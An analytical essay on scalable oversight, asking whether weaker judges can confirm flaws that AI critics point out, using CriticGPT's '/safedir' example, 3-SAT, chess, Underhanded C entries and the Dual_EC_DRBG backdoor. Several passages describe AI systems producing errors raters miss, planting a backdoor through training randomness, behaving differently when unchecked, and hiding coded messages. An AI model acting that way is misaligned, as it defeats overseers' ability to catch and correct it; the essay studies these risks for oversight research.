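# Whether a flaw becomes checkable by a weaker judge once it is pointed out

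## The claim that an error is easy to check once someone points it out

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot assess unaided. In many of its proposals, a second AI system looks for mistakes in an answer and reports them, and a person only has to decide whether each reported mistake is real. These proposals assume that confirming a mistake takes much less skill than finding it.

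The *judge* is the person or model that decides whether an answer, or a complaint about it, is right. The *critic* is the person or model that looks for flaws, and a *critique* is a statement that an answer has a particular flaw, with any reasons the critic gives. The judges considered here are *weaker*, meaning less able at the task than the system that produced the answer.

Developers rely on human judgement because no formula can score most of what they want from a language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train ChatGPT, people compare several responses to the same request. The developer trains a second model to predict which responses people prefer, then adjusts the chatbot to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Testing also depends on people, since a typical benchmark is a list of questions with an answer key that people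 wrote or checked.

Training of this kind rewards whatever the raters like. The model isn't penalized for an error they miss, and if the error makes the answer look better, training reinforces it. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) warned that models may learn to produce work that looks good to people but contains errors they systematically overlook. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) wrote in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that typical people could already no longer consistently evaluate models' output without help. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "post-comprehension regime" in which people can no longer write hard questions reliably, verify a proposed answer key or assess a whole solution.

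The proposed remedy is a critic, whose job in OpenAI's announcement is to point out flaws that a person would otherwise miss. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, the paper behind that announcement, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write critiques of summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. In the paper's terms, an unaided judge gets a question and an answer and must say whether the answer has a flaw. An aided judge also gets a critique and must say whether the critique is valid. Saunders and colleagues call it "a key assumption" that judging the help is simpler than judging the original work, and give the example that verifying a bug in code is easier than finding one.

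They did not set out to test the assumption. They chose some artificial tasks partly because critiques of the answers were easier to evaluate than the answers themselves. In one task, the model must assign true or false to variables so that every clause of a logical formula holds. A critique names one clause that fails, and anyone who can read the clause can check it. This is a sensible way to build a test bed, but tasks chosen this way can't count as evidence that errors in general are easy to check once someone points them out.

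Marro and colleagues make a stronger claim about a narrower range of subjects. They write that in fields such as mathematics and computer science, checking one alleged error "remains tractable and sound" even when nobody can verify the whole solution. They contrast certifying a 50-page proof with checking whether one disputed step follows from the step before.

### Evaluation and generation

Jan Leike, who co-wrote the OpenAI critique papers and later moved to Anthropic, gave the claim its most general basis in a February 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He imagined a language model that writes an entire codebase. People are bad at finding all the bugs in a codebase, but if somebody tells him which input triggers a bug and which line is wrong, he can go to the line and look. He treated this as an instance of the general principle that evaluation is easier than generation.

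Leike's essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) gives several pieces of support for this claim. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that computers can quickly check solutions to some problems they cannot quickly solve. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. Leike also estimates that a paper submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes its authors over 1,000 hours and its reviewers about twelve. Separate reviewing committees still agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

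The conference figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Most submissions are rejected, so two committees that rejected papers at random, at the usual rate, would agree more than half the time. The reviewers are also researchers in the same field as the authors. They are short of time, which puts them in a very different position from a judge who lacks knowledge of the field.

The principle that evaluation is easier than generation also only partly supports the claim about errors. If a critique is treated as something that has to be generated, then evaluating it should be easier than writing it. But the easier task can still be too hard for a given judge. If a flaw takes ten years of training to find and five to confirm, the principle holds, but a judge with no training still can't confirm the flaw. Oversight requires a check that the particular judge can do with the time and tools available.

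Leike himself gives exceptions. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is yours, and buyers of nutritional supplements cannot evaluate them without laboratory equipment. Deliberately deceptive answers from an AI system may also be much harder to evaluate than honest ones. His example is a malicious AI that plants a backdoor in another model only by controlling the randomness used in training. A reviewer who does not know that this is possible will miss it. A critic could point to the line that sets the random numbers, but the reviewer would still have to work out whether a choice of random numbers can create a backdoor.

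The talk also sorts tasks into levels. People can judge "level one" tasks alone, and "level two" tasks with the help of an assistant they trained only on level-one tasks. Leike hoped to automate much of alignment research (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at level two, which he described as research without flaws that people could confirm if someone pointed them out. Read strictly, that description includes research whose flaws nobody can confirm even after hearing about them. Leike said that knowing whether a given proposal belongs at level two was one of the core difficulties. He also considered a bug that can be proved only with a complicated test case. Judging the test case then becomes a hard task itself, and he would use another assistant to look for bugs in the test case.

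His argument for optimism is that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers could not convince each other either, and every developer would have to rediscover each good idea alone. That is a fair point about experts talking to experts, but it is little evidence about a judge who lacks the field's training.

### The "/safedir" critique

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues asked programmers to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the folder "/safedir". McAleese and colleagues later used the same task to demonstrate CriticGPT, a critic model they had trained, printing an answer by ChatGPT alongside CriticGPT's critique. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reproduces the code.

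ChatGPT's function converts the requested path to a full path from the top of the file system and rejects the request if the resulting text doesn't start with "/safedir". CriticGPT highlighted the line with this test and called it insecure: "Users could exploit this with symlinks or by naming directories similarly." It recommended using Python's `commonpath` function, or some more robust method.

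A reader who has never programmed can confirm the complaint about similar names. The path "/safedir-old/x" passes the test because its first eight characters are "/safedir", even though the file is in a different folder. CriticGPT did not supply this example, but a reader can construct it from the hint in a few seconds, and so does not have to take CriticGPT's word for anything.

The complaint about symlinks is harder to check. A symlink, or symbolic link, is an entry in a folder that stands for a file or folder somewhere else. Suppose "/safedir/link" is a symlink to the system's password file, "/etc/passwd". The function accepts this path because its text starts with "/safedir", and the operating system then follows the link and opens the password file. This explanation is easy to follow, but the code does not show whether it is true. That depends on whether the conversion to a full path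 (Python's `abspath`) replaces a link with its real destination before the test. If it did, this part of the critique would be false.

Python's *os.path* documentation confirms the complaint. On most platforms, `abspath` only tidies up the text of a path, and the documentation warns that this kind of tidying can change the meaning of a path that contains symbolic links. A different function, `realpath`, resolves links. A judge who reads the manual patiently can therefore verify the complaint, but without the manual, or the idea of looking there, the same judge can only accept or reject it unchecked.

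Then there is the recommended repair. The documentation defines `commonpath` as returning the longest sub-path that several paths share, and its entry contains no mention of symbolic links. Because `commonpath` compares whole folder names, it cures the problem with "/safedir-old". It does nothing about symlinks unless the programmer resolves them first. Four requests show the difference:

| Requested path | Original test | `commonpath` instead | `realpath` first, then `commonpath` |
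|---|---|---|---|
| /safedir/notes.txt | opens | opens | opens |
| /safedir/../etc/passwd | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| /safedir-old/x | opens, wrongly | refuses | refuses |
| /safedir/link (symlink to /etc/passwd) | opens, wrongly | opens, wrongly | refuses |

CriticGPT's phrase about a more robust method allows for fixes other than the one it names, but a programmer who made only the named fix would have solved one of the two problems and probably believed that both were solved.

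Perry and colleagues give a rough idea of who would notice the flaw. They counted a solution as secure only if it blocked both symlinks and "..", the notation for moving up a folder. Of the participants with an AI assistant, 12% wrote a secure solution, against 29% of those without, or about four people in each group. Those who succeeded mostly either knew already that a path must be reduced to its true location before it is tested, or learned this from a web search. Code with `commonpath` alone would have been graded only "partially secure". The study measured writing, though, and someone who forgets about symlinks while writing may well see the problem at once when a critic mentions them. Still, many people who can program would probably have read the recommendation of `commonpath` and found nothing wrong with it.

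### Upholding and confirming

To *locate* a flaw is to say where it is and what it is, which CriticGPT did for both problems. To *uphold* a critique is to accept it as valid, for any reason. To *confirm* a critique is to uphold it when it is true, on grounds that the judge has checked. A reader might try "/safedir-old/x", see that CriticGPT was right about names, and therefore accept its point about symlinks as well. This reader has confirmed the complaint about names but only upheld the one about symlinks. The verdict is "valid" in both cases, so an experiment that only counts correct verdicts cannot distinguish the two cases.

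A judge who upholds a critique on trust will often be right, as it would be here, but the verdict adds no information to the critique. If a judge accepts nine in ten true critiques and nine in ten false ones, its acceptance leaves everybody as uncertain as before about whether a critique is true. Oversight was meant to help people decide whether to rely on the system that wrote the answer, but they still have to decide whether to rely on the critic. The critic can even be the same system, since Saunders and colleagues used one model both to write some of their summaries and to critique them.

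A long record of correct critiques can give people grounds to trust a critic. OpenAI's stated long-run aim was to build assistants that people could trust with all the cognitive labour of evaluation. But a record includes only critiques that somebody could check, so it supports trust in other critiques only if the critic behaves the same way when nobody can check. Leike raised the possibility that it would not, since a system might understand better than its supervisors which tasks they can evaluate, and do as it likes on the rest. The record is still useful evidence, but somebody has to confirm critiques to build it, and it is weakest for critiques that nobody could confirm.

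### Five premises

The plan to oversee strong AI systems through critics works only if all of the following hold.

1. The flaw has something to point at.
2. The critic finds the flaw and states it.
3. A judge who could not have found the flaw can confirm it.
4. The judge turns down false critiques.
5. The judge can tell how much the flaw matters.

OpenAI acknowledged that its CriticGPT work dealt with errors that a critic can point out in one place, while real mistakes can be spread across many parts of an answer. A critic may also fail to report a flaw it detects. The models that Saunders and colleagues trained were better at recognizing that an answer was flawed than at describing the flaw, and the gap did not clearly close as the models grew.

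More capable critics may shrink that gap, but they do not by themselves improve the judge, and two of the premises are about the judge: that it confirms true critiques and that it rejects false ones. Both must hold, since a judge can accept every true critique by accepting everything. Marro and colleagues include the rejection of false critiques in their definition of a verifier, which leaves open whether real judges meet that definition. OpenAI reported that its own trainers sometimes made mistakes after seeing problems that CriticGPT had invented.

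To train CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues needed people to rate its critiques of code, but they worried that these people "may struggle to validate" critiques that made obscure claims. So they had each rater insert a bug into the code before rating critiques of it. The rater already knew where one real bug was and could easily see which critiques had caught it. This clever solution works by sparing raters the task that is assumed to be easy, which is checking whether an error someone else points out is real.

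Judging how much a flaw matters is another separate skill. Critics produce many of what McAleese and colleagues call nitpicks, complaints that may be true but hardly matter, and a judge who confirms several of them may mark down a good answer. In the "/safedir" case, the importance of the symlink problem depends on who can create files in that folder. If strangers can upload links there, the function may expose the whole machine. If only the administrator can, any links may be there on purpose, and blocking them could break something that worked. CriticGPT's comment doesn't include this information, and a judge who had only just learned what a symlink is would be unlikely to ask for it.

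## What it takes for a flaw to have a short, checkable proof

Only some mistakes have short disproofs, however able the judge is. Marro and colleagues explain the difference most exactly. They define a *witness* as an object that certifies an error, such as a counterexample to a claimed lemma, a test that a program fails, or a contradiction between two steps. A *witness-admitting domain* is a kind of task whose wrong answers have witnesses that a judge can verify from a local excerpt of the answer.

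Their judge, which they call a verifier, has a *budget* of time, tools and effort for each check. Within that budget it returns one of three verdicts on a witness: upheld, rejected or unresolved. They also require the verifier to be sound, meaning that it never upholds an invalid witness. The third verdict makes soundness easier to achieve, because a verifier that can't tell whether a witness is valid may say so instead of guessing. But soundness alone doesn't make a verifier useful, since one that always answers "unresolved" is also sound.

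If a sound verifier upholds a witness of an error, the answer is wrong, but if critics look for a witness and find none, the answer may still be wrong. A rejected critique doesn't prove the answer right either, because under the scoring rules of Marro and colleagues, a critique that names the wrong fault in a faulty answer counts as rejected.

An answer's survival is still some evidence that it is right, and how much depends on how often critics find witnesses for wrong answers. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are wrong and critics find witnesses for 40 of those. Then 60 answers survive, and about 17% of them are wrong. If critics find witnesses for only 10 of the wrong answers, 90 survive and about 44% of them are wrong. Without an independent way to grade the answers, people in a field can't tell which of these situations they are in.

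Marro and colleagues also let critics complain that an answer is obscure, meaning that it skips or blurs steps the judge would need in order to check it within budget. The witness is then the gap itself, such as a major claim with no justification. This stops a model from winning by being incomprehensible, but an upheld complaint doesn't show that the answer is wrong, because a correct proof that is too hard for the judge can also lose this way.

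### One clause and one digit

Two of the artificial tasks that Saunders and colleagues used show how much the work of checking a witness can vary. One is 3-SAT, the task of making every clause of a logical formula true. Each clause joins three parts with "or", and each part is a variable or its negation. Their example has nine variables, and the model's answer sets *a* and *f* to false and *g* to true. The critique names the clause "not *g*, or *f*, or *a*". All three parts are false, so the clause is false and the answer is wrong.

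The judge only has to look up three values and know what "or" and "not" mean, even if the formula has a million clauses.

The other task is addition. The question is 505579 + 900050, the model answers 1505629, and the critique states that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. This looks just as local as the clause, and in this sum it nearly is. A second sum, 555555 + 444445, shows what can go wrong. Before any carrying, the columns add up as follows:

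| Column, counted from the right | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 505579 + 900050 | 14 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 12 | 9 |
| 555555 + 444445 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 |

In the first sum, column 5 adds up to 0, or 1 with a carry, so it can't pass a carry to column 6. Column 6 therefore adds up to 14 whatever is further right, and the judge can confirm that its digit is 4 by looking only at columns 5 and 6.

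In the second sum, column 6 gives a 9 if no carry arrives and a 0 if one does. Columns 2 to 5 each pass on a carry only if they receive one, so the sixth digit depends on column 1. There, 5 + 5 makes 10 and starts a carry that runs through every other column, so the total is 1000000 and the sixth digit is 0. If the second number ended in 4 instead of 5, the total would be 999999 and the sixth digit would be 9. A judge who added up only column 6 would reject a true critique.

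In both sums the critique concerns a single digit of the answer, so both flaws have a "local" witness by definition. The definition limits only how much of the *answer* the judge has to read. Only the budget limits the rest, including how much of the question the judge must work through and what the judge must look up elsewhere. For example, the symlink complaint about the "/safedir" function concerned one line of code, but the fact that settled it was in Python's manual. So a domain can be witness-admitting even when a particular judge has to return "unresolved".

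Whether a flaw has a short proof also depends on the form of the answer. If the model had to write down every carry along with the total, any wrong total would come with at least one column where the two digits and the incoming carry don't match the digit and carry written down. A critic could name that column, and the judge would need to check only that column, even in the second sum. This is a good reason to require models to show their working, and probably the best defence of the obscurity rule.

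### When every alternative has to fail

An unsatisfied clause refutes a proposed set of values, but not the claim that *some* set of values works. Suppose a model only has to state whether a formula can be satisfied. If it wrongly answers no, a critic can give values that satisfy the formula, and the judge can check them. If it wrongly answers yes without giving any values, the critic has to show that every possible choice fails. There are 512 choices with nine variables and about 10³⁰ with a hundred.

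Some unsatisfiable formulas have a short proof that covers all the choices at once, but nobody knows a type of short proof that exists for every unsatisfiable formula, and most complexity theorists doubt that there is one. Marro and colleagues accordingly list existence claims without an explicit example, along with subjective judgements, among the things that lack witnesses. The flaw here is definite, but a critic may have no short proof of it.

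Chess has both sorts of claim. Suppose White makes a careless move that lets Black's knight attack the king and queen at once. No white piece can capture the knight, so the king must move, and then the knight takes the queen. Anyone who knows the rules and the value of a queen can confirm the blunder in a minute. The judge does have to check that every reply fails, but there are few to check because a king can move to at most eight squares.

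Now suppose White makes a quieter move that loses only if Black plays perfectly for the next twenty turns. The critic claims that Black has a reply to this move, then another to whatever White does next, and so on until White is lost. One game in which White loses does not prove this, because White might have defended better. If White has three sensible choices at each turn, a complete refutation covers 3²⁰ games, or about 3.5 billion. Some of these games will reach the same positions, which shortens the refutation, but not enough for a person to check it.

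The judge could take White's side and try to survive. A grandmaster who kept losing would learn something about the position, but a weak player would learn very little, because they would lose to a strong opponent even from a good position. The critic may therefore have correctly identified the bad move and explained why it is bad, but still have given the judge no way to confirm the critique.

### The analogy with complexity theory

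Computational complexity theory has names for these differences, and Saunders and colleagues used them to argue that critiques are a natural form of help. The theory is mostly about yes-or-no questions. A method counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as the square or the cube. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve fast in this sense.

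NP contains the yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check fast. "Can this formula be satisfied?" is in NP, because a set of values that makes the formula true is such a proof. The class co-NP contains the problems where every "no" has such a proof. "Is this formula true for all values?" is in co-NP, because one set of values that makes the formula false proves that the answer is "no". Every problem in P is in both classes, because a computer can solve it fast without being given a proof.

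Saunders and colleagues compare people to computers limited to polynomial time, and AI models to computers with unlimited power. In this analogy, a model that learns by imitating people can help them settle questions in P, because people must solve a problem before they can demonstrate the solution. If people instead rate what the model produces, they can settle questions in NP and co-NP, because they only have to check what the model finds.

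A critic takes the pair up to the next level, where a typical problem asks whether there is an answer with no recognisable critique. In symbols, for a question $q$, the problem is whether

$$\exists a\ \forall c\ \neg R(q,a,c),$$

where $a$ ranges over answers, $c$ ranges over critiques, and $R(q,a,c)$ means that the judge recognises $c$ as showing a flaw in $a$. The answers and critiques must be reasonably short, and the judge must be able to compute $R$ fast.

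A standard example is a formula with two groups of variables. The task is to set the first group so that the formula is true for every setting of the second. A critique is a setting of the second group that makes the formula false, and the judge confirms it by substituting the values. Without the critique, the judge might have to try every setting of the second group. The critic helps more here than in 3-SAT, where the judge could find a failing clause alone by checking each one. Saunders and colleagues suggest using this problem to test debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge, because valid critiques are easy to recognise but it is hard to tell whether one exists.

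Adding critiques of critiques leads to even higher levels. The claim about the long chess game has many such layers, because it alternates between "there is a reply" and "whatever White does".

All of this assumes that the judge can recognise a valid critique. The fast check $R$ is part of the definition of the class, so a problem without such a check doesn't qualify. The theory therefore shows only that if a judge can recognise valid critiques, the judge and a critic together can settle some questions that the judge probably couldn't settle alone. It can't show that critiques of legal advice or security code meet this condition. If they don't, an answer with a serious flaw can pass under the formula because nobody can make the judge recognise the flaw.

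In a discussion they label "highly speculative", Saunders and colleagues suppose only "for the sake of argument" that people can determine the truth once they have critiques. They also mention the risk that a model can detect security vulnerabilities it cannot explain to people. One reason they give for worry is that heuristic or statistical judgements may often be right but hard to justify, just as people can tell a photograph of a cat from one of a dog without being able to explain how. A critic that recognises flaws this way may be very accurate but unable to offer a proof that a weaker judge could check.

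Marro and colleagues make the same assumption in a different place. In their scheme, a critique is valid if the verifier upholds it within budget, and an answer counts as correct if no valid critique of incorrectness or obscurity is found. The scheme therefore depends on the verifier being sound. They describe the witness-admitting property as a hypothesis that only some domains fully satisfy, and they warn that their method could give false assurance if models learn to make errors that a judge with a limited budget misses.

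A fast computer is also an imperfect model of a person who lacks training. In the theory, the input contains everything relevant to the problem, and difficulty is measured in steps. The judge of the "/safedir" critique might not have thought to open the manual, and running time does not measure that.

### Wentworth's objection

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued against the more general slogan, that verification is easier than generation, in a short post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. His main point is that people who take the slogan from P and NP have picked their examples from NP, which is by definition the class of problems where checking is easy. They can conclude only that checking is easier than finding *among problems where checking is easy*. He rightly called this "rather a less impressive claim", and even that assumes that P and NP differ, which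 nobody has proved.

He then gave an example in which verifying is harder than generating. It is trivial to write a program that halts (finishes running), such as one that prints a single word, but no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it halts.

Several commenters objected to the example. One pointed out that it compares creating your own instance with judging any instance someone else provides, which are different tasks. Another noted that whoever generated the program gave no proof that it halts. A judge can demand a proof and reject any program whose proof is too hard to follow.

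The most technical correction concerned proof systems, which are sets of rules for what counts as a proof and how to check it. The commenter wrote that P and NP classify problems, not particular proof systems. Within one fixed proof system, proofs can be harder to check than to generate. But if an algorithm finds a proof whenever one exists and reports failure otherwise, we can define a second proof system in which every proof is blank and checking means running that algorithm. Checking in the second system is no harder than generating in the first. So for a fixed problem, if we can choose the proof system, verification is never harder than generation.

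That corrects the slogan, but it does little to help a weak judge. In the second system, the judge "verifies" the answer by solving the whole problem, which a weaker judge can't do. Wentworth's point about NP still holds after the correction, because the argument for critics depends on checks that are easy for the judge.

The halting problem can also show a more serious limit than the post uses it to show. If a model wrongly claims that a program runs forever, the step at which the program stops proves the error. The judge can check this by running the program, although that may take longer than any sensible budget allows. If a model wrongly claims that a program stops, running it never settles the matter. A critic can sometimes point to a loop with no exit, but no sound system of checkable proofs covers every program that runs forever. If one did, a computer could run any given program while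 searching through all possible proofs that it never stops. Either the program would stop or the search would find a proof, so the computer would decide the halting problem, which is impossible.

So some definite, factual errors have no witness, and better critics or judges could not find one. Such errors may still be uncommon in useful work. Programmers can mostly avoid them by accepting only programs that obviously stop, as some of the commenters recommended. This is the obscurity rule again, with the same drawback of rejecting good programs whose merits are hard to see.

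Two other commenters gave examples in which a flaw is easier to prove than its absence. One described a loop in which an AI reports a problem, people fix it, and the AI looks again. Each report may be easy to check, but the loop never gives people a reason to believe that the code does what its owners want. The other commenter considered whether a plan contains a hidden, coded message. Someone could in principle prove that the message exists by decoding it, but nothing in the plan itself would prove that there isn't one.

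Whether oversight needs to catch every flaw depends on its purpose. In one discussion, a participant observed that reviewing a paper is easier than writing it only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. Another replied that a meaningful chance of being caught is enough to make delegation to AI work. That seems right for sloppy work and ordinary cheating, where a critic gets many chances and a missed error does little harm. It is a much weaker answer when a single missed flaw could be a disaster. Participants also disagreed about whether a true report of a software vulnerability can be hard to confirm, which is an empirical question.

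### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 the gap between finding and checking narrowed for 3-SAT itself. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for $n$ variables, where $c$ is some fixed number above zero. OpenAI published an algorithm that beats this bound for every such $c$. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gave its running time on his blog, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), as

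$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\,2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})},$$

where $m$ is the number of clauses. An internal Claude model found another such algorithm, which appeared in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both refutations come with proofs that a computer has checked in Lean, a language for writing mathematics in a form that software can verify.

The new bound still grows faster than any fixed power of $n$, so 3-SAT is not known to be in P, and P versus NP remains open. Nothing has changed in practice either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider calculates from OpenAI's parameters that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input.

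The refutation does weaken the case for treating these gaps as settled facts. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reprints one blogger's reasons, written two years earlier, for believing that P and NP differ. His reasons are that many people have looked for a fast method for satisfiability and failed, that such a method would also solve every other problem in NP quickly, and that it is his opinion. He says none of this is a proof. The first reason, the failed searches, also applied to the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

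Whether P equals NP matters little to a judge of critiques. A clause with three false parts refutes a proposed answer to a 3-SAT question, however hard or easy it is to find a correct one, and this would hold even if P equaled NP. Nor would a proof that P and NP differ show whether errors in a medical diagnosis have short, checkable proofs. Leike cites the belief that P and NP differ as support for optimism about evaluation, but the critic plan doesn't need that belief, and the belief isn't enough to support the plan.

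The hypothesis illustrates the difference between a counterexample and a claim about every alternative. OpenAI and Anthropic each needed only one algorithm to refute it, while proving it would have required showing that no algorithm is fast enough. A proof that P and NP differ would also have to rule out infinitely many algorithms, and a June post on Computational Complexity (2026) reported that researchers had no viable approach.

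But a judge cannot confirm the counterexample by running it, because it behaves like brute force on every input that fits in a computer. The judge needs the proof that it becomes faster than brute force on large enough inputs. Lean can check that proof line by line, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Szeider checked the statement in OpenAI's version and found that it correctly states the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound. Fortnow, who has spent his career on such questions, had good grounds for upholding the refutation when he wrote that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast", though he had not verified the proof himself.

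## Whether a software vulnerability can be real and still hard to confirm

Under Wentworth's post, Wentworth and Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, argued about vulnerability reports. Christiano agreed that it is extremely hard to tell whether a piece of code has a security problem. He said this was because an attacker can concentrate on hiding one flaw in one place, while a defender has to look everywhere. A critic who names the place removes this disadvantage. In practice, Christiano wrote, a correct claim that code has a security problem is quite easy to verify, and that is what matters if people use AI systems to help with oversight. He asked Wentworth for an example of a vulnerability whose existence is really hard to verify.

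Christiano's explanation works well for flaws that are hard to find only because there is so much code to search. It explains less of the "/safedir" case, where a judge who has been shown the right line still has to know what `abspath` does with a symlink.

Wentworth replied that he would not expect to notice such counterexamples even if they were common. If a true report is very hard to verify, it is also hard to verify that it is a counterexample, so nobody having produced one is very weak evidence that they are rare. He offered jury trials as indirect evidence. They are notoriously unreliable, which suggested to him that a lawyer can sometimes point out a real hole in the other side's case without the jurors being able to verify it.

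Christiano answered that difficulty comes in degrees. People can look for reports that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to verify, and for reports that take a lot of expertise. They can also try to construct hard examples. If Alice claims a software vulnerability and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can eventually prove it by attacking the system. Christiano had looked at some entries to the Underhanded C Contest, a contest for deceptive code, and thought lay people could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

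The point about degrees is a good reply. If there were many true reports that nobody could confirm, there should also be many that take an expert a week to confirm, and people would notice those. But Wentworth's worry still applies to a team that closes every report it can't verify, because the team may never learn which of those reports were true. The jury argument is weaker because, as another commenter pointed out, courts may explain the criteria badly or jurors may ignore them, and neither would mean that jurors can't follow a valid criticism.

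Christiano's evidence from the contest has two gaps. He was estimating how lay people would judge the entries, and he did not report testing this. He also wrote that he had not seen attacks that took much expertise or time to recognise as *plausible*, but a false report can be plausible too.

In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guessed that Christiano thinks verification is generally "easy" in some sense, which would make delegating work viable. A commenter objected that this is a completely different claim from verification being easier than generation. The objection is right, but oversight requires checking to be easy for the judge, not just easier than finding the flaw.

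### Underhanded C

The Underhanded C Contest asked programmers to write short, readable code in the language C that looked innocent and secretly misbehaved. In 2013 the task was to measure how many friendships separate two users of a social network, and the hidden aim was to gain access to strangers' accounts. Alex Olson won with 54 lines. The organiser explained the trick in *2013 Winners* (XcottCraver, 2014). One file reserves a small space for the result of a validity check. Another file writes that result as a larger number, which spills into the neighbouring space that holds the distance between the two users. If the attacker's account is called "!!!", the spilled number means "closest possible friend".

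A judge who finds this hard to follow can still confirm the flaw by opening an account called "!!!", adding no friends, and seeing that it has full access to everyone else's account. This is the sort of case Christiano had in mind.

The 2015 task was harder to judge. Two imaginary countries have agreed to destroy nuclear warheads, and a program must check that each warhead is real. It compares the warhead's gamma-ray spectrum, a row of counts at different energies, with a reference spectrum and outputs only yes or no. Linus Akesson won with a program that accepts certain fakes. In *Faking Fissile Material*, Akesson (2016) says the program is 66 lines long and invites readers to find the flaw before reading his explanation.

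The flaw is that two of his files use the same name, `float_t`, for different kinds of number. In one file it means a number that takes up eight bytes of memory. The other file takes its definition from C's standard mathematics library, where it normally means a number of four bytes. The second file does the comparison, so it reads every eight-byte count as two four-byte numbers. One of these is zero and has no effect. The other is a badly squashed version of the count, which can be worked out from the standard formats for the two kinds of number:

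| Count in the spectrum | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number used in the comparison | 2.56 | 3.39 | 4.48 | 7.76 |

A count of 1,000 therefore looks less than twice as large as a count of 10. The comparison also covers only the first half of the spectrum, because the code reads each number as taking up half the memory it does. *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (XcottCraver, 2016) explains that a country could remove most of the fissile material from a warhead and still get a "yes".

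With this explanation, a patient judge can see that the name has two meanings. To do so, they have to learn that C handles each file separately and look up the mathematics library's definition, which isn't in the 66 lines. Alternatively, they could run the program on a spectrum it should reject. Either way, the work probably takes an hour or two and no special training, which supports Christiano's view.

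Two related claims are much harder to confirm. One is that a country could build a warhead with the necessary spectrum. To judge this, the organisers looked beyond their own knowledge of C and delayed the results so that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that sponsored the challenge, could review the entries from the viewpoint of actual inspectors. The other claim is that the programmer planted the bug on purpose. The contest gave extra points for flaws that the author could plausibly deny, so in the best entries a judge can confirm the bug completely and still not know whether it was sabotage.

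The contest is also a biased sample. Its rules favour short, readable programs, and entrants had to explain the trick. A flaw that makes sense only to someone who knows a very large program would score badly, however dangerous it was. A few short entries were confusing even with an explanation. Simon Nicolussi's 2013 entry mixes up two copies of a user's record, and XcottCraver, who had judged such code for years, began the discussion of it with "This one still has me confused". The remark may be partly a joke, since the explanation that follows is clear enough.

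### The skeleton key to Dual_EC_DRBG

Dual_EC_DRBG is a better candidate for Christiano's counterexample. It is a random number generator that the US standards agency NIST approved in 2006. Such a generator stretches a small secret number into a long stream of numbers that look random. Some of these become secret keys and others are sent openly over the internet, so it must be impossible to work out later numbers from earlier ones.

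The random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG relies on two fixed points, $P$ and $Q$, on an elliptic curve. The standard printed their values without explaining how $Q$ was chosen. In August 2007, Microsoft researchers Shumow and Ferguson gave a short talk, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, showing that anyone who knew a certain secret number could predict the generator's output.

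A toy version of the generator uses ordinary numbers. Let $P=2$ and $Q=8$, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. At each step the generator has a secret number $r$. It publishes the remainder of $8^r$ and keeps the remainder of $2^r$ as its secret for the next step. If $r$ is 7, it publishes 12 and keeps 13. An eavesdropper sees only the 12. But $8^4$ leaves the remainder 2, so $Q$ raised to the fourth power gives $P$. Anyone who knows this can raise the published 12 to the fourth power and get the remainder 13, which is the secret for the next step.

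On the real curve, multiplying points takes the place of raising numbers to powers. If $e$ is the number for which $eQ=P$, then

$$e(rQ)=r(eQ)=rP,$$

so the owner of $e$ can get from the published $rQ$ to the secret $rP$. The generator does hide 16 bits of each output, but that leaves the attacker only about $2^{15}$ possible secrets to test. In the toy version, anybody can find the key by trying a few powers. On the real curve nobody knows a practical way to find it, but a person who picked the key first and calculated $Q$ from it would have it already.

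Shumow and Ferguson demonstrated the attack by replacing $Q$ with a point they had made in this way. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's secret state. So a judge could use algebra to confirm that a key to the official $Q$ existed, and could watch the attack to confirm that a person with such a key could break the generator. Neither check could establish whether anybody had the key to the official $Q$. Shumow and Ferguson said they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door.

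The security expert Bruce Schneier noted in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* (2007) that whoever produced the constants could have the key, and that neither NIST nor anyone else could prove otherwise. He therefore advised people not to use the generator under any circumstances. NIST replied in a letter that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have," the secret numbers, and kept the generator in its standard.

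Proof that someone had the key would have been short and easy to check, because the key itself was the proof and one multiplication on the curve would confirm it. But anyone who had the key also had the most reason to hide it, and no proof of this kind could show that nobody had it.

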